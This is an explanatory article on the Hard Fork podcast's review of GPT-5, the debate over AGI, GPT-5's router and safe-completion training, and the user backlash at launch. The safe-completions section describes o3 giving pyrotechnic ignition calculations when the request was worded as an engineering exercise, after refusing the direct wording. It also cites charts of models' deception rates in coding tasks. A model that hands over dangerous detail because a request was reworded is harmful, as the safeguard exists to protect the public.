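# Hard Fork on the launch of GPT-5 and whether AGI is near (August 2025)

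## The episode, its hosts and the model they reviewed

GPT-5 is an artificial intelligence system that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. It came more than two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI had reserved the number 5 for a milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. On 8 August, Hard Fork, a weekly technology podcast from the New York Times, published *GPT-5 Arrives, and We Try the New Alexa+* (2025). The hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, gave their first impressions of the model in the episode. People were already starting to argue over whether GPT-5 had brought AGI nearer or had shown that progress was slowing.

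Part of that argument is about how to define AGI. A definition may require only that a system match people across a wide range of tasks, or it may also require the system to keep learning after its release, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the lack of such learning as one reason when he told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI.

The episode's title, date (8 August 2025) and length (about 72 minutes) come from podcast directories that carry the show's feed. The directories also reproduce the one-paragraph show notes, which are the only record of the broadcast used here. According to the notes, the first half covered GPT-5 and drew on the hosts' "initial testing" and a press briefing with Altman. Newton, who also writes the technology newsletter Platformer, attended the briefing. In the launch-day Platformer column *GPT-5 is alive*,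 Newton mentions good experiences with the model "today" and a wish to use it more, so Newton's testing, at least, had been brief.

The second half of the episode was about Alexa+, a new version of Amazon's voice assistant that runs on generative AI. The hosts had early access and were underwhelmed. They took their complaints to Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and the Echo speakers. He explained why it is a major computer science challenge to run Alexa on a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind ChatGPT.

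### The show and its hosts

Hard Fork grew out of a programme on cryptocurrency, meme stocks and the metaverse, which Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times* pitching to the newspaper as "Not Gonna Make It". The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, left a podcast at the paper, and Roose and Newton took over its feed in October 2022. The show's name is a cryptocurrency term, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the launch, and the hosts came to focus almost entirely on AI. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) dates the show's wider fame to its fourth month, when Roose published a long and unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

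Over nearly four years and some 200 episodes, the pair interviewed Altman twice, Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic twice and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind three times. They ended the show in September 2026 to start their own company. NPR, the American public radio network, distributes its first programme, Machine Gods. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that Roose promised the programme would adopt "AI realism" and treat the technology as neither a path to utopia nor one to catastrophe.

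Newton's partner has worked since January 2025 as a software engineer at Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with GPT-5, above all for programmers. Newton disclosed this at the top of the launch-day column. Platformer's *Ethics policy* adds that the partner found the job independently, is not a source for Newton's reporting and does not pass on confidential information. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. They became engaged in February 2026.

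The other connection is the Times itself, which published the show and sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in December 2023. It alleges that they trained their models on millions of its articles without permission. OpenAI replies that such training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. In April 2025, the case joined about a dozen similar ones before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. It is still open. The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September 2026, as The New Indian Express reported in *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). That month, the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. By 11 November, he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups but had not yet taken up the question, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright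 Fight*. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, and the news organisations want damages for each article.

Both connections are to parties that stood to gain if GPT-5 did badly, one a competitor of OpenAI and the other its opponent in court. This is a reason to read the hosts' criticisms of the model with some care, but it is not evidence that they slanted their criticisms. A listener who knew of both connections could take them into account.

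### How GPT-5 worked

The name GPT-5 covered several models. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), described "one unified system" with three main parts. A fast model answers most questions, and a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, takes the harder ones. A router sends each question to one or the other. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o and o3, and many had never tried a reasoning model.

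According to OpenAI, the router bases its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer needs tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction from the user.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of Australia. The question is short, needs no tools and includes no request for special care, so the router sends it to the fast model, and the reply begins almost at once.

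Suppose the same person pastes in several hundred lines of a payroll program and asks why it overpays everyone who joined in February. Because the question is complex and answering it may require running the code, the router passes it to the reasoning model, which produces a long internal "chain of thought" before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical and safety document that accompanied the release, says that reasoning models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. They also learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Here the model might check the date format first, find that it doesn't explain the error, and then check how the program counts days in a short month. The user waits longer, and OpenAI uses more computing power.

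Questions that look easier than they are can trip up the router. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every and one of the reviewers with early access, gave an example that Newton quoted on launch day. When Shipper photographed a passage from a novel and asked what was happening in it, GPT-5 without reasoning would sometimes confidently make things up. When he told it to "think longer", the answer was accurate. Users could therefore correct the router through the prompt, and OpenAI suggested the wording "think hard about this". Paying users could also pick the reasoning model, called GPT-5 Thinking, from a menu.

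OpenAI continued training the router after release, using records of when people switched models, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct. If many users switched away from the fast model on a certain kind of question, that counted as evidence that the router should send such questions to the reasoning model. The design depended on the router, which malfunctioned at launch.

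There were further versions. Subscribers to the most expensive individual plan, Pro, could use GPT-5 Pro, which is the reasoning model with a setting that spends extra computing power on several lines of reasoning in parallel. Anyone who reached a usage limit dropped to a smaller "mini" model. OpenAI matched each part with an older model:

| Part of GPT-5 | Its job | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Quick answers to most questions | GPT-4o |
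| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions, with reasoning first | o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | The longest reasoning, for Pro subscribers | o3 Pro |
| gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini | Questions beyond the usage limit | GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini |

In ChatGPT, the new system replaced GPT-4o, o3 and several other models for all signed-in users. Software developers, who use OpenAI's models through a programming interface, could instead call the reasoning model directly, without a router.

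All this makes it hard to say how good GPT-5 is. A free user past the limit and a Pro subscriber could enter the same prompt on the same day and get answers from models of very different strength, yet both would say they had tried GPT-5. OpenAI also warned that free users might wait a few days for full reasoning. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 survey of the model family, argues that OpenAI deliberately left the meaning of "model" unclear in the way it presented the system.

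The same difficulty affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. GPT-5 had two scores on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with short answers. Without web search, the reasoning model answered 55% correctly in OpenAI's tests and the fast model 46%. For the launch post, OpenAI ran its models at a high setting for "reasoning effort", which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The published figures therefore measured the system at its best and aren't directly comparable with a first impression formed in a day of ordinary use, when the router chose the model.

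### Why the number 5 raised expectations

A new whole number in the name of an OpenAI model had come to stand for a large jump. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each followed a much bigger round of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This approach relied on the scaling laws, which are measured patterns showing that a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. The relation is roughly a power law, so each further cut of the same percentage in the error that training can still remove takes the same multiple of computing power, perhaps ten times as much, and then ten times as much again.

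Progress along such a curve is fairly predictable, but each step takes far more resources than the last. The curve describes errors in predicting text, so it does not show how much more useful a model with a slightly lower error will seem to its users.

Krietzberg wrote in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, an article from launch day, that many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024, about a year after GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 first. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the scale of the GPT-5 project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then put GPT-5 off again in April while releasing o3 and o4-mini.

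OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5 was Orion, as Altman wrote on X when announcing it. A week before the GPT-5 launch, the technology news site The Information published an account of Orion's troubles. According to Platformer's summary, the model had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations, and GPT-4.5 made little impression when it appeared. OpenAI had thus built a candidate for GPT-5 but released it as GPT-4.5. One person who had worked on the models told The Information that as late as June 2025 nothing in development seemed good enough to be called GPT-5.

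That account relies in part on an unnamed source, but it fits the public record of delays and substitute releases. It also helps explain why people could judge the launch so differently. Those who had waited since March 2023 for one much stronger model received a combination of models with a router. The change could be considerable for someone who had used only the free version of ChatGPT, because it now included reasoning, but someone who already relied on o3 had less to gain. John Licato, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of South Florida, told Krietzberg that the new system was better than what came before but still a disappointment "given that it's the big version number".

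## Altman's claim and the hosts' views

Altman briefed reporters on Wednesday 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. He called the model "a major upgrade" and "a significant step along the path to AGI". He also said it was not AGI and that the scaling laws still held. These claims are independent of one another and need different kinds of evidence.

### What Altman claimed

Altman compared a conversation with GPT-5 to one with "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). He also called GPT-5 the best model in the world for coding, writing and health care knowledge (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*). In OpenAI's tests on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering, GPT-5 did better than the company's other models.

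The occupation tests are evidence that GPT-5 is an "upgrade", but not that it is the "best in the world", which would require a comparison with Google's and Anthropic's models. Blind trials on people's own work would be better evidence for both claims. Altman's case would be weaker if people who already relied on o3 saw no improvement, or if rival models did equally well at the tasks he named.

Whether GPT-5 was a step toward AGI is harder to test, because nobody knows what steps lead there. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, evidence of progress would be a growing share of paid work that a model can finish unaided and to a professional standard. Outperforming o3 shows that GPT-5 is an improvement, but not how far it is from AGI. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an article on whether AI has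 plateaued, compares Altman's arguments with this definition and finds them "remarkably unspectacular".

Altman said GPT-5 was not AGI because it lacked several important things, including continual learning after release, which he said "feels like it should be part of AGI". GPT-5 can use new facts in the text it is given, but the model itself does not change after training. OpenAI's definition of AGI does not explicitly require learning. Altman's view is compatible with that definition if a worker who never learns on the job would fall short in most jobs, which seems likely.

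Researchers soon measured this gap. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. One of them is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives both models zero on every part of it, so GPT-5 had made no measurable progress since GPT-4 on the ability Altman singled out. It did improve on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind during a task, where its average score rose from 25 to 43.8 out of 100.

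Researchers disagree about how much a zero should count. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally, so a system that scores 90% for speed still gets nine points out of 100 for it, even if it scores nothing for memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be called generally intelligent. One remedy is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so that a high score in one area cannot make up for a near-zero score in another. GPT-5's working memory scores were 100 for text, 50 for combining different kinds of input, 25 for images and 0 for sound. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* puts the geometric mean at 1.9.

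The writer Robin Sloan takes the opposite view in *Winter Garden*, arguing that AI has already become very general and that people in the industry "fixate on what's still missing", perhaps because they feel that AGI should have changed more. Sloan and Reynolds disagree about what the word "general" requires, so testing can't resolve their disagreement. But GPT-5 lacks continual learning under either definition.

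A reporter asked Altman whether the scaling laws still held. According to Platformer, he said that they "absolutely" did, and that OpenAI saw "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us". He said models would get smarter with more computing power, better data and better "environments", the settings in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. He admitted that this would take investment at "an eye-watering rate".

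In the quoted remarks, Altman did not specify what would grow by an order of magnitude, or tenfold. If he meant prediction error in pretraining, the claim is easy to test by training larger models and checking whether the error keeps falling along the expected curve. But he also said that OpenAI kept "finding new dimensions to scale on", which makes the claim broader and harder to refute, because gains from reinforcement learning could count in its favour even if pretraining stalled. GPT-5 was poor evidence either way because OpenAI had designed it to balance capability against speed and cost; the later training runs discussed below are better evidence.

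Altman had a financial reason to speak well of scaling. OpenAI was reportedly in talks over a share sale that would value it at $500 billion, and its Stargate project aimed to invest up to the same amount in American data centres by 2029. That spending makes sense only if more computing power keeps producing better models. His statement that GPT-5 fell short of AGI deserves more trust because OpenAI had little to gain from it beyond lower expectations.

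### Newton's launch-day verdict

In his Platformer column, Newton accepted that GPT-5 was better but thought the improvement mattered most to people who had never paid for ChatGPT. Tens of millions of them would now use a reasoning model for the first time. He expected it to feel like buying a new iPhone after a few years, "meaningfully improved across lots of dimensions" and yet "still just an iPhone". He already used o3 to check columns for errors before publication, so he was guessing how other people would feel.

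Newton thought that GPT-5 had not leapfrogged its rivals in coding "or any other domain, really", or made possible the entirely new ways of working that might move large numbers of people from one chatbot to another. He imagined sighs of relief at Google and Anthropic. In prediction markets, where people bet on future events, Google overtook OpenAI as the favourite to have the best model at the end of August. Newton also expected the release to set off another argument about whether AI was "hitting a wall". The column's subheading included the phrase "AGI remains elusive".

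Newton relied heavily on other people's tests. The reviewers with early access were all pleased, but none quite said that GPT-5 had transformed their work. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests each new model by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, called it "my new favorite model". He found it competent and said it "rarely screws up", but did not consider it a dramatic departure from earlier models.

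Opinions on programming were more divided. Shipper thought GPT-5 was a "very good programmer" but a step back from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Mckay Wrigley, an AI developer, said Claude Code running the Opus model was "still king and frankly it's not close". Michael Truell, chief executive of the company behind the code editor Cursor, called GPT-5 the smartest model his team had seen. He was speaking on OpenAI's launch broadcast, where criticism was unlikely. Shipper and Wrigley had no such constraint, and their agreement is better evidence than Newton's opinion alone would be, because of the connection to Anthropic that the column disclosed.

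GPT-5's clearest advantage was price. OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens, the word fragments into which a model divides text. Google charged the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Anthropic charged $15 for Claude Opus 4.1, twelve times as much. A developer would pay 25 cents for GPT-5 to read 200,000 tokens of code and $3 for Opus to do the same. The total cost also depends on how much the model writes, so input prices alone don't determine which model was cheaper for a given task. Still, a developer might choose GPT-5 for its price without thinking it the best programmer.

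Newton also cautioned that there is no worse day to review a model than the day of its release. It had taken months of using models from three companies to conclude that o3 was the best for most of Newton's purposes. The caution applies to both the column and the podcast, because a day is long enough to compare prices and notice speed but too short to find out how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work.

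### Safe completions

Newton praised the change in GPT-5's safety training with little reservation. Chatbots had usually either answered a risky question in full or refused. With "safe completions", GPT-5 is trained to give the fullest answer that OpenAI's safety rules allow. Newton compared this to an earlier debate about social networks, in which academics and moderation teams called for options between leaving a post up and taking it down.

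Newton's example, a question about setting off fireworks, comes from OpenAI's research. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The researchers put the question to o3 in two forms. The first was worded like an engineering exercise and asked for the electrical values needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered with calculations and a list of parts. The second asked for the same values but began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. Because o3 was trained to judge the intent behind a question, changing the wording was enough to get the information.

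GPT-5 received the neutral version and withheld the values, explaining why. It pointed to fire safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. Newton presented safe completions as a remedy for frustrating refusals, but in this case the new model was stricter than the old one, although its refusal came with better help.

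The method works mainly through the reward that the model receives in reinforcement learning. One grader scores each answer for safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose, using invented scores, that a complete set of dangerous instructions gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer with general guidance and useful alternatives gets 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Over many rounds, training moves the model towards answers like the third, because "helpfulness" includes good alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as direct compliance.

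Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in safety training. In the smaller models, the new method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent. It left safety about the same on malicious prompts but raised helpfulness on them by more than one point on a four-point scale.

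Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and any response with safety advice gets at least one point more. But human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached a similar result. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts and found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56% of cases and less helpful in 32%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, but the results from the controlled pair and the human reviewers make a real improvement likely.

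Newton said safe completions were the first effort of this kind he was aware of, and thought rivals had shown little initiative. Yuan and colleagues themselves cite a precedent from February 2025, when Anthropic reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within policy and more helpful, though without OpenAI's explicit formula. The approach has since spread, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that moves beyond bare refusals. It proposes a way to make a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive while still keeping them.

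### How near Roose thought AGI was

The episode's show notes don't include a verdict on GPT-5 from Roose. In a Times column in March 2025, five months before the launch, Roose expected at least one company to claim it had created AGI, "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year". Roose defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. The column also ran in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*.

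Roose gave two main reasons. First, people inside the AI companies were alarmed by the speed of progress, and independent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio agreed with them. Second, the models were visibly improving. GPT-4o had scored 9% on a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, and o1, a reasoning model released several months later, scored 74%. Roose found it implausible that anyone who regularly used these systems for serious work could think they had "hit a plateau". He acknowledged in the column that shortages of energy or chips might slow progress, or that AGI might need further breakthroughs, but he argued for preparing now even if AGI did not arrive until 2036.

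Critics objected to the reliance on insiders. Max Read, in *The AI backlash backlash*, quotes Roose's earlier report of being asked at parties, twice in one month, "are you feeling the AGI?" Read considers people in the industry a poor guide to its progress. Roose's column did concede that executives profit from hype, and the mathematics scores do not depend on insiders' opinions. But a jump on one mathematics test is weak evidence of progress in most other kinds of work. Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, counts both Roose and Newton among those who think AGI is imminent. That description fits Roose's column much better than Newton's verdict on GPT-5.

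Roose had predicted a claim of AGI, and one came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Roose was right about the timing. The column had also predicted arguments over whether such a system was "real" AGI and said that they mostly wouldn't matter. That may be true of the label, but Altman's caveat about GPT-5 concerned an ability, and an employer would want to know whether a system can learn a job, whatever it is called.

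### "AI realism" in 2026

Newton and Roose published a joint position, "AI realism", when they launched Machine Gods in October 2026. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) places it between two camps. Sceptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender think that flaws in large language models will keep them from anything like superintelligence. Accelerationists, whom the hosts associate with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its Republican allies, want government to advance and spread AI as fast as possible. The hosts offer "considered uncertainty" and say that "nothing is inevitable".

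The sceptics make a claim about what the technology can do, while the accelerationists' claim is about what governments should do. Someone could think that language models will reach AGI and still want strict regulation, so a position between the two camps doesn't imply a date for AGI. The hosts intend to take warnings of catastrophe seriously, because the people giving them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They also point out that AI has yet to deliver the miracles that AI companies' chief executives promised, which is close to Newton's complaint about GPT-5.

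Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, published on 6 October 2026, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The publisher's description on Porchlight Books' page defines AGI as a system "capable of outdoing humans at almost anything". This is a higher bar than the definition in the 2025 column, which required only that a system be able to do what people can. Kirkus Reviews (2026) quotes Roose's fear that "we are running out of time" to align such machines with human values. Executives have been fighting over the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more, according to NPR's summary of the book in *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026).

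Roose discussed the year in AI with David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, in an interview released on 20 November 2026. The description of The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* lists the year's main concerns as rogue agents, job losses, opposition to data centres and fears of human extinction. In the 2025 column, Roose still had to persuade readers that AGI was worth taking seriously.

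## How users received the launch

Altman was already answering complaints about the launch on 8 August 2025, the day Hard Fork published its first impressions of GPT-5. Within a week, OpenAI had reversed several of its decisions. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Newton calls the episode the largest user backlash in the company's history.

### The first ten days

The trouble started five minutes into the livestream on Thursday 7 August, when OpenAI showed a bar chart of programming benchmark scores whose bars did not match their labels. FlowingData (2025), a site about data graphics, pointed out that the bar for o3 (69.1%) was no taller than the bar for GPT-4o (30.8%), while the bar for GPT-5 without reasoning (52.8%) was taller than both. A later chart of how often the models were deceptive in coding tasks gave GPT-5 a shorter bar than o3, although GPT-5's rate was labelled 50% and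 o3's 47.4%.

GPT-5's correct deception rate was 16.5%, about a third of o3's, according to Analytics Insight. One mistake made GPT-5 look better and the other overstated its deception rate threefold, so they look more like haste than intent. Altman called the errors a "mega chart screwup" in a post that Futurism's *Off the Charts* quotes. He told Reddit users that people had been working late and were very tired, VentureBeat reported.

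GPT-4o, o3 and the other older models disappeared from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the presenters on the livestream had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan also faced new limits. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* lists these as 80 GPT-5 messages every three hours, and 200 a week when users selected the reasoning model themselves. Messages that the router sent to the reasoning model did not count towards the 200, so subscribers with hard questions depended on the router to choose that model.

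GPT-5's router broke on launch day. In a post on Friday 8 August, reproduced in Willison (2025), Altman explained that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. By then users had posted many examples of simple mistakes. In one, GPT-5 failed to solve 5.9 = *x* + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79).

Complaints filled r/ChatGPT, the Reddit forum for the product's users. When Altman and colleagues took questions on Reddit that Friday, the most common demand was to bring back GPT-4o. One person wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an "evocative image" and then promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. He also promised to double the usage limits, show which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually.

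GPT-4o returned for Plus subscribers over the weekend. On Sunday 10 August, Altman said that paying users should expect 3,000 reasoning queries a week, fifteen times the launch limit for Plus. On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored more of the old models, as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports. The same update put GPT-4o in the main menu for all paying users, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash*. On Thursday 14 August, OpenAI changed GPT-5 to give it some of GPT-4o's "warmth".

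### Grief, broken workflows and suspicion

Users were angry for at least three reasons, which much of the coverage did not distinguish. Some missed GPT-4o's personality. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Newton quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression and praised a warmth that "felt... human". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that such attachment seemed "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technologies. He also wrote that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used in their work.

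People who used GPT-4o for work had a practical complaint. Someone who has spent months learning which prompts produce usable copy from GPT-4o may have to start again with its replacement, even if the replacement is better on average. One creative professional called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". This person needed a warning and time to adapt.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) tried to measure both reactions. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts published on X between 6 and 14 August. They found attachment to the model in about 27% of the posts, dependence on it for work in 13%, and both in 6%. About half of the posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice, but there were only 31 posts in the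 "forced" group.

The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people who adopt the hashtag "keep4o" are not a fair sample of ChatGPT's users. The percentages therefore describe the protesters and don't measure how common either feeling was among the hundreds of millions who said nothing. Wu's larger collection, 61,846 posts up to March 2026, has the same bias and similar results. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement, and only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working with the model.

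Many protesters would have said they missed the older model's empathy, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, rejects the idea that the newer models had less of it. It suggests that the protest was grief at losing an attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

Other users suspected that OpenAI was saving money at their expense. They could no longer see which model was answering, and the fast model costs less to run than the reasoning model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some accused the company of deliberately misleading them. Newton thought the distrust was reasonable because platforms will push people to the cheapest option whenever they can.

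The broken router explains why many hard questions got weak answers on the first day, without any need to assume bad faith. But it doesn't explain where OpenAI set the threshold for reasoning once the router was working again. Outsiders couldn't check this, so showing the name of the model was a useful concession. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected. Wu's account of this policy partly vindicates the suspicious users, since OpenAI was overriding their choices. However, OpenAI said it did this for safety, and it sent some of those conversations to a reasoning model, which is unlikely to have cut costs.

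### One name for very different models

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had tested GPT-5 before its release, offered a short explanation of why people disagreed about it. In a remark that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 August, he said that someone who asks "GPT-5" a question sometimes gets the best available AI and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available", and that the model might change within a single conversation. He pointed to rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where GPT-5 came first at its highest reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

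Judging by the scores on the botched programming chart, users could gain or lose a lot depending on which GPT-5 model answered them. A free user who moved from GPT-4o (30.8%) to GPT-5's reasoning model (74.9%) got a system that solved more than twice as many of the problems. But the fast model (52.8%) scored about 16 percentage points lower than o3 (69.1%), so a subscriber who had always chosen o3 got a weaker system if their question went to the fast model.

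This fits Newton's guess that the improvement would matter most to people who had never paid. It also means that the early disappointment came disproportionately from experienced users, who had the most to lose when the router chose the wrong model and were the most likely to write about it. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds that GPT-5 was strongest at turning an idea into a working website or app, which produces fewer shareable examples than a new image generator.

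William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that each earlier step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, while the step from four to five "was not noticeably better". "That's what people are upset about," he said. This may well explain the reaction of developers and people who follow the industry, but many of the #keep4o protesters would have objected to losing GPT-4o however large the jump had been.

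### Newton's lessons and the second episode

Newton's column on the backlash opens with a funeral held on 2 August in a San Francisco warehouse, where about 200 people mourned Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had just shut down. Newton had found it easy to dismiss many of them as eccentrics, but after the GPT-5 launch he saw the event as a preview of what AI companies should expect. He had never felt attached to GPT-4o or o3 himself and disliked their formulaic prose.

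He drew three lessons:

- Companies should not withdraw a model without warning unless it poses a risk of catastrophic harm. People need at least several months to move to another.
- They should let users control which model they use, and where they can't, they should tell users which one is answering.
- Products with hundreds of millions of users are hard to change. Newton compared ChatGPT, with 700 million a week, to Google Docs, whose team added features slowly because users hate change.

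The advice about control has a drawback, since the menu of models that GPT-5 replaced had confused many people. Andrew Sharp argued in Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, that the changes power users hated appealed more to mainstream users. OpenAI's compromise, an automatic default with optional manual settings, partly satisfies both groups.

Newton also expected ChatGPT's size to encourage slower changes, but he was wrong. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and withdrew it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

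Hard Fork returned to the subject on Friday 15 August, in an episode whose title begins with "GPT-5 Backlash". The title also lists an interview with Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, and a game called Hot Mess Express. Podchaser's directory listing, *GPT-5 Backlash + Perplexity C.E.O. Aravind Srinivas on the Browser Wars* (2025), gives the title and date. According to the show notes from The New York Times, the hosts discussed the criticism, why it had surprised OpenAI, and what it showed about the "deepening emotional relationships" between people and chatbots. The notes recommend Newton's column and a Times article on chatbots that draw people into delusions.

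### Altman's dinner with reporters

The evening before that episode appeared, Altman and other OpenAI executives had dinner in San Francisco with Newton and nine other reporters. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," Altman said. OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with a better model and had not considered how attached some people were to the old ones. When asked whether he had felt any grief for GPT-4o himself, Altman said, "I had not an ounce of that."

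*Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman thought "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. A tenth of 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would still be 700,000 people. Altman also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

Newton reports that Altman said at the dinner that revenue from the API, the programming interface for developers, had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch. In The Verge's account of the same dinner, excerpted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, Altman said that API *traffic* had doubled in 48 hours. His own post on 8 August also referred to traffic. Newton mentions that the restaurant was loud and that he relied on handwritten notes. Altman may have said both things, but the claim about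 traffic has better support. Traffic can double without revenue rising, for example if developers send twice as many requests at half the price.

### What became of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. That was about two weeks' notice, well short of what Newton had recommended. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users could not select it, so that figure probably understates its popularity among users who could. The #keep4o campaign was busier that February than it had been the previous August, according to Wu. Under OpenAI's published schedule, developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o through the API until 14 January 2027, while GPT-5 is due to be retired earlier, on 11 December 2026.

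### What the reception can show about AGI

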